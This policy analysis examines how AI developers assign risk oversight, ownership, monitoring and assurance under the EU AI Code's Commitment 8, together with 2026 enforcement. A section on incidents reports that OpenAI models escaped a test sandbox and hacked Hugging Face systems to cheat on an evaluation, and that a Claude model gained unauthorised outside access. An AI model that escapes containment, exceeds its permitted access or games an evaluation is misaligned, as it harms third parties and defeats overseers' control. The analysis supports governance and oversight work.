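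OpenAI commits to presenting the Irish directors with material updates to the framework, but it is hard to judge how much they can do because OpenAI does not disclose whether they see model test results or can stop a release. Choosing the Irish board may also not qualify for the presumption in Measure 8.1, which calls for a specific committee or a suitable independent body. OpenAI mentions no committee of that board and does not explain what would make the full board independent.

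OpenAI refers readers to its older *Preparedness Framework* for more detail. Under that framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group comes closest to filling the support and monitoring role, but the standard arrangement requires at least one top executive who does not run research or products. OpenAI has posts that might qualify, such as chief compliance officer, but mentions them only as able to propose updates to the newer framework.

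On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement on its alignment with the Code. OpenAI wrote that its two frameworks inform decisions about risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting, security, incident response, outside expertise and updates. The list does not include the allocation of responsibility, and the statement does not name anyone who holds a responsibility.

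Google's framework has become less specific about who is responsible for managing risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, the February 2025 version named three internal councils that might approve Google's response when a model neared a dangerous capability. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in April, names no post or body. Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which is almost the wording of Measure 8.1, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. Neither statement shows whether Google has a risk officer. The changelog lists the description of the governance structure as an addition but does not explain what happened to the councils.

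The table below compares these documents with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's column may be out of date because the company issued a new version of its policy in February 2026.

| Responsibility | OpenAI, 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, May 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Mentioned, no holder named | Board of directors | Missing |
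| Ownership | Missing | No holder named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases; ownership unclear | Risk owners, with few details |
| Support and monitoring | No holder named; Safety Advisory Group gives advice | Reviews mentioned, no holder named | Responsible Scaling Officer | Missing |
| Assurance | Audits of security; no one assigned to the whole process | Reviews mentioned, no holder named | Yearly outside review of procedures; no internal audit function named | No audit function |

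The companies' disclosures are weakest on assurance. None of the four named a person or team whose job is to tell the board whether the risk processes as a whole are adequate. The Code also leaves providers the most freedom here, so the AI Office cannot assume that a company with a vague public summary has a strong audit function.

### What a published role can prove

A gap in the table is weak evidence that nobody holds the responsibility. A company with a strong head of audit would gain some credit by mentioning the post, but the Californian fines give even a well-run company a reason to publish less. OpenAI may still have named all four holders in the Framework it gave the AI Office.

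A published commitment is also weak evidence of what a company does. SaferAI's researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company can likewise name a risk officer and then ignore that officer's advice.

Records of particular decisions are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute describes one from the GPT-5 system card, a report OpenAI published with the model. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and concluded that one version, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the company's "High" capability threshold, so OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before deployment. The group had evidently done some work and reached a conclusion inconvenient for the company. But this is OpenAI's own account, and one case does not show what happens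 when the group and the leadership disagree.

In 2025, Anthropic went further by releasing two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR, alongside its pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Both teams could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the removals were appropriate. The reviews are closer to assurance than anything in the frameworks, but they covered only one report, not the company's whole risk process.

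A Signatory could use the same method for its allocation. An outside reviewer could read the full Framework and publicly confirm that it names a suitable holder for each responsibility, while the rest stayed confidential. To check whether the holders do their jobs, the reviewer would also need to interview staff and read board minutes and audit reports. The AI Office can ask a provider for such records, but the public sees only what the provider chooses to release.

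## August to December 2026: enforcement, incidents and the Commission's report on Commitment 8

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask a provider for board minutes or audit reports but could not punish a refusal. The Office and national authorities started to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

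### The Commission's powers and staff

The Commission can now request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Each power could affect how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk:

| Power | Article of the Act | Possible use for Commitment 8 |
|---|---|---|
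| Demand documents and information | 91 | Obtain job descriptions, risk committee minutes and audit reports |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Compare the results with the provider's own risk assessment |
| Require measures | 93 | Require new safeguards and, arguably, a change in who is responsible |
| Fine | 101 | Penalise a breach of the Act or a misleading answer |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

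The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code. To fine a Signatory that had no risk officer, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and could cite the missing officer to help explain the failure. It could more easily fine a company that falsely told the AI Office that it had an independent audit team, because the false answer alone would be grounds for a fine, even though the Act does not require such a team.

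Under Article 93, a provider in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate it, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. Commitment 8 counts as a mitigation under the Code, so a provider might offer to move its risk officer out of the research department. If the Commission made that offer binding, the provider would have to adopt an arrangement that Measure 8.1 leaves optional.

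The AI Office can learn less about a provider's organisation from its power to evaluate models, but the results can help it decide what to investigate. If it found a hacking ability that the provider's staff had missed, it could ask who had chosen the tests and whether the auditors had reviewed that choice.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had supported a call to expand the Office's AI Safety unit to 100 people, in a statement available on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reports that the Commission is hiring. In October, however, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still noted criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

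The AI Office's small staff makes Commitment 8 particularly hard to enforce. One official can read a company's description of its responsibilities in an afternoon, but officials would have to interview people and compare their accounts with records of past disputes to find out whether the risk officer can contradict the head of research in practice. The AI Office will probably do this for only a few companies, most likely after something has gone wrong.

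Employees could fill part of the gap. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An engineer who knows that the auditors never saw a worrying test result can now tell the regulator directly. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could see who influences a launch, but they might also come to share the views of the people they work beside, as risk staff at banks sometimes did.

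### The first requests for information

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have finished their preparations, including drafting their documentation and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply.

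It is not publicly known whether any question dealt with the allocation of responsibility inside providers, but this was not among the three topics that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has named. She told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her naming them in Dublin five days later as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

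The topics do come close to it. A provider can hardly explain how it keeps a model inside a test environment without saying which team is in charge of that environment. "External evaluation" concerns the model rather than the company, though the term sounds like assurance. Monitoring how customers use a model is also separate from monitoring the executives responsible for its risks.

The AI Office may also have had less need to ask, because signatories must send it their full Frameworks, which describe who is responsible for what. It could sensibly follow up by asking for evidence that the arrangement has worked at least once, such as the minutes of a meeting at which the overseers questioned a release.

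### Who wrote the October report, and whether it binds anyone

On 28 October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the legal analysis of Commitment 8, under catalogue number KK-01-26-176-EN-N. The catalogue entry lists DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, as the author. Either its staff or outside experts may have drafted the text, since Commission departments publish work by both.

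The report is almost certainly not binding. EU law gives binding force to regulations, directives and decisions, and a department's report is none of these. The abstract in the European Commission's catalogue also describes the results as "practical recommendations". The Code it interprets is itself a weak instrument. Schwab and colleagues note that the reason given for deleting the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry was that codes "have limited legal effect". Advice on how to read such a code is unlikely to have more. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

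The report could still matter in practice, because the AI Office would find it awkward to fault a company for following advice that its own department had published. The EU's courts have held that the Commission needs good reasons to depart from its own guidelines on how it will use its powers. A company could make the same argument about this report, but it would be weaker, because recommendations to providers are not a promise about enforcement.

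Ignoring the recommendations is not in itself a breach of the Code. A company that does so would be wise to record why, since the AI Office is likely to ask.

### How the report interprets Commitment 8

According to the abstract, the report asks how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. It uses three common methods of legal interpretation:

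- **Literal interpretation** looks at the ordinary meaning of the words.
- **Systematic interpretation** looks at the surrounding text and at related law.
- **Teleological interpretation** looks at the purpose of a term or law.

The analysis also takes account of general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*.

These methods give different answers on whether a risk officer may receive a bonus that depends on launching a model on time. A literal reading allows it, because Measure 8.1 does not mention pay. Systematic interpretation counts against it, because Measure 8.3 treats incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as a sign of a healthy culture. The EU's banking directive, which the Code draws on for its definition of the management body, also requires banks to pay control staff independently of the performance of the business areas they control. The purpose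 of Measure 8.1 counts against the bonus too, since the risk officer would lose money by raising a valid concern.

Proportionality complicates the answer. A start-up that pays everyone partly in shares may be unable to hire a good risk officer on salary alone, and shares that the officer cannot sell for several years create less pressure than a launch bonus. A company could also object that the drafters knew banking law and chose not to copy its rule on pay. Measure 8.1 probably does not forbid the bonus, but a company that pays one would likely struggle to show that its risk officer is suitable.

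Including "related law" may be the most useful part of the method. The Code doesn't define terms such as "suitable independent body", and banking law's rules on board committees, heads of risk and conflicts of interest can help to interpret them. Those rules can't simply be transferred, because a bank needs a licence and accepts much closer supervision in return for it.

### What the report settles

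The abstract supports three readings of the 2025 text. It describes Measure 8.1 as requiring providers to "define and allocate" all four responsibilities, so a company cannot define assurance in a policy without appointing anyone to do it. It describes Measure 8.2 as requiring resources for "those who have these responsibilities", so auditors are as entitled to staff and computing power as the risk officer. It also treats describing the allocation in the Framework as compulsory.

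These points matter most to a company that had hoped to do very little, but they are tentative because the short description in the catalogue leaves out qualifications. The Code requires Signatories to allocate the responsibilities only "as suitable" for their structure and complexity, a phrase the description omits.

The abstract names oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance but does not define them. It therefore leaves the harder questions open, such as who conducts risk assessments, whether a small firm's head of research may also monitor the risks, and what counts as equivalent to internal audit. These questions all concern Measure 8.1, the report's main focus.

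The recommendations are implementation priorities for each of the three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A checklist suits a small regulator because officials can ask every company the same questions and compare the answers. It also suits a compliance department that wants to finish quickly. But a company could tick the box for a risk committee that never disagrees with anyone, so a good checklist would require evidence, such as the date the committee last questioned a launch.

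The report arrived late, almost 15 months after the underlying duties began to apply to providers and 12 weeks after the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Signatories had to write their first Frameworks without this advice. They must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, so many will be able to compare their arrangements with the checklist by the end of 2027.

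### A clearer standard for outside evaluators

The AI Office has been more specific about the independence of the external evaluators who test systemic-risk models. A week before the report on Commitment 8, it published the results of a workshop on these evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the Office is developing a system to score them on their qualifications and independence. They should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

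Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal on 15 July 2026. They were generally positive but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. Independence is hard to score because the provider usually pays the evaluator. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one provider may be reluctant to publish bad news about it, even if the contract guarantees complete freedom to publish. The AI Office presents the proposal as its current view, which may change.

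The scoring system is meant for people who test models, not for auditors who examine companies. Measure 8.1 would benefit from a similar system, because it leaves the provider to judge whether its own assurance is appropriate. Some criteria would need to change, because an internal auditor is paid by the company and can never be financially independent of it. The score would have to depend instead on who can dismiss the auditor and who sets the auditor's pay.

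### When the safety test causes the harm

The incidents of summer 2026 happened while developers were testing their models. In July, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a secure environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Stan reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet and then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

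The Code's standard arrangement does not fit these cases well. It treats testing as a way of controlling risk and allows the risk officer's staff to do it. But a test of hacking skills gives a model difficult targets and a reason to attack them, often with its safeguards switched off. If the risk officer's staff run such a test and the model escapes, they have helped to create the risk they were supposed to monitor.

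If a chief risk officer's staff run such a test and the model gets out, the risk officer is responsible both for the activity that failed and for monitoring whether the company manages such activities safely. The ban on combining roles may not prevent this conflict, because a company could plausibly argue that a safety test is not a core business activity. The better solution is for someone else, such as the head of research or the head of security, to own the test environment. The risk officer's staff could still choose and run the tests, but could not start a dangerous one until the owner confirmed that the model could not get out.

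Neither company is reported to have publicly disclosed who owned the containment of the tests, whether anyone had warned that the environment was too weak, or when its board learned of the breaches. If managers ignored a warning, that would suggest a failure of ownership, whereas if nobody had looked for weaknesses, the failure would lie more with monitoring and assurance.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to both the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. If the duty is uncertain, whether an incident gets reported depends largely on who inside the company decides. Under Measure 8.1, the risk owners manage the response to serious incidents, but they also have the most to lose from a report. A company could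 reduce this conflict of interest by giving the risk officer the right to report without the owners' consent.

The AI Office may know much more than the public about such cases. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring Signatories to report a root-cause analysis and any patterns they detected while monitoring the model. A thorough root-cause analysis would explain which controls failed and who was responsible for them.

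### Anthropic's late discovery

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. The company had been slow to detect one of them, which raises the question of how well it handled support and monitoring. An executive with that responsibility should make sure that somebody reads the records of what models do during tests, or that software flags unusual actions. Any long delay matters at a company that releases models often. The delay may have come from a gap in responsibilities, with each evaluation team checking whether its test had produced a valid score and nobody checking what else the model had done. It could also have come from a technical fault, if the company's monitoring system missed this kind of action. The public record doesn't show which it was.

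Someone with authority over every evaluation team has to be responsible for restricting what models can access during tests, for example by cutting off the internet. The people running the evaluations may object, because some abilities are hard to test realistically without the internet.

Assurance should come later. An auditor would ask whether the search that found these cases was likely to find all of them, and whether the teams were still following any new rules after six months. Anthropic cannot fully answer the first question through its own investigation, however careful.

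### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

OpenAI paused part of its work more than once in 2026, which is good evidence that somebody there had the power to stop expensive work and used it. Schuett had worried that developers would avoid pauses because of their cost. The pauses alone do not show whether the executive who ran the training made the decision, or whether a risk officer, the chief executive or the board had to insist. If the owner of the risk stopped the work voluntarily, ownership worked as the Code intends, but if the board had to overrule the owner, the pauses are better evidence for oversight than for ownership.

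OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also described new reviews. Reviews could help fill a gap in the Code, which does not assign the release decision to anyone. A review before staff began to use a model and another before its release would each require somebody to make and record a decision. But if the research department both argues that a model is safe and approves the argument, the review may add little to what the department already believed.

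The power to pause is of little use if the employee on duty must first get approval from several executives, or fears being blamed for a false alarm. The company should therefore decide in advance who may order a pause without asking permission. The public summary of OpenAI's EU Framework names the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight. A report on each pause, including the reasons for restarting, would give those directors specific decisions to review.

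### What an outside review can add

In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report and an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company. METR had access to internal data for the assessment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

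An auditor who checks only procedures would probably have missed this, because Anthropic could have followed every step of its process for writing the risk report and still reached a conclusion that was too reassuring. METR could challenge the conclusion because it had its own view of the evidence and the technical skill to defend it. The main weakness in the Code's version of the third line is that few internal auditors have that skill.

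On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing does not prove that METR's work caused the change, but a board would benefit from having both judgements before deciding what extra precautions the company needs.

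METR's work also shows the limits of an outside check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that the public cannot see. METR was also judging an estimate of progress, so its conclusion does not establish whether Anthropic's risk officer had questioned the August report before publication, or whether the board had asked for the review. Under Measure 8.1, outside assurance should reach the supervisory function or another suitable independent body, but publishing a report does not guarantee that the directors discuss it.

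### The planned investigations

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches. According to a Euronews report that Constantin describes, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail on what had happened and on whether the models had breached any organisations based in the EU.

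Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated the Commission's position that it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received". The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by then.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts the research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the provider places the model on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on the incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

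The wording of Article 2(8) favours the companies, at least for a model they never release. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and that duty would have little effect if all development before release were exempt. The purpose of the Act also supports a narrower exemption, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. OpenAI may have a weaker claim to the exemption for Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. Stan describes Sol as the company's flagship, and the exemption would be hard to apply if OpenAI had already released it.

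The outcome will affect how much of a company's work the allocation of responsibility under Commitment 8 has to cover. Under the Code, Signatories should already take models in development into account in their Frameworks. If the exemption protects internal tests, a Signatory that makes no one responsible for containing them may depart from the Code, but the Commission could not easily fine it. Otherwise, investigators can ask both companies who was responsible for the test environments, who checked them, and what the directors knew.
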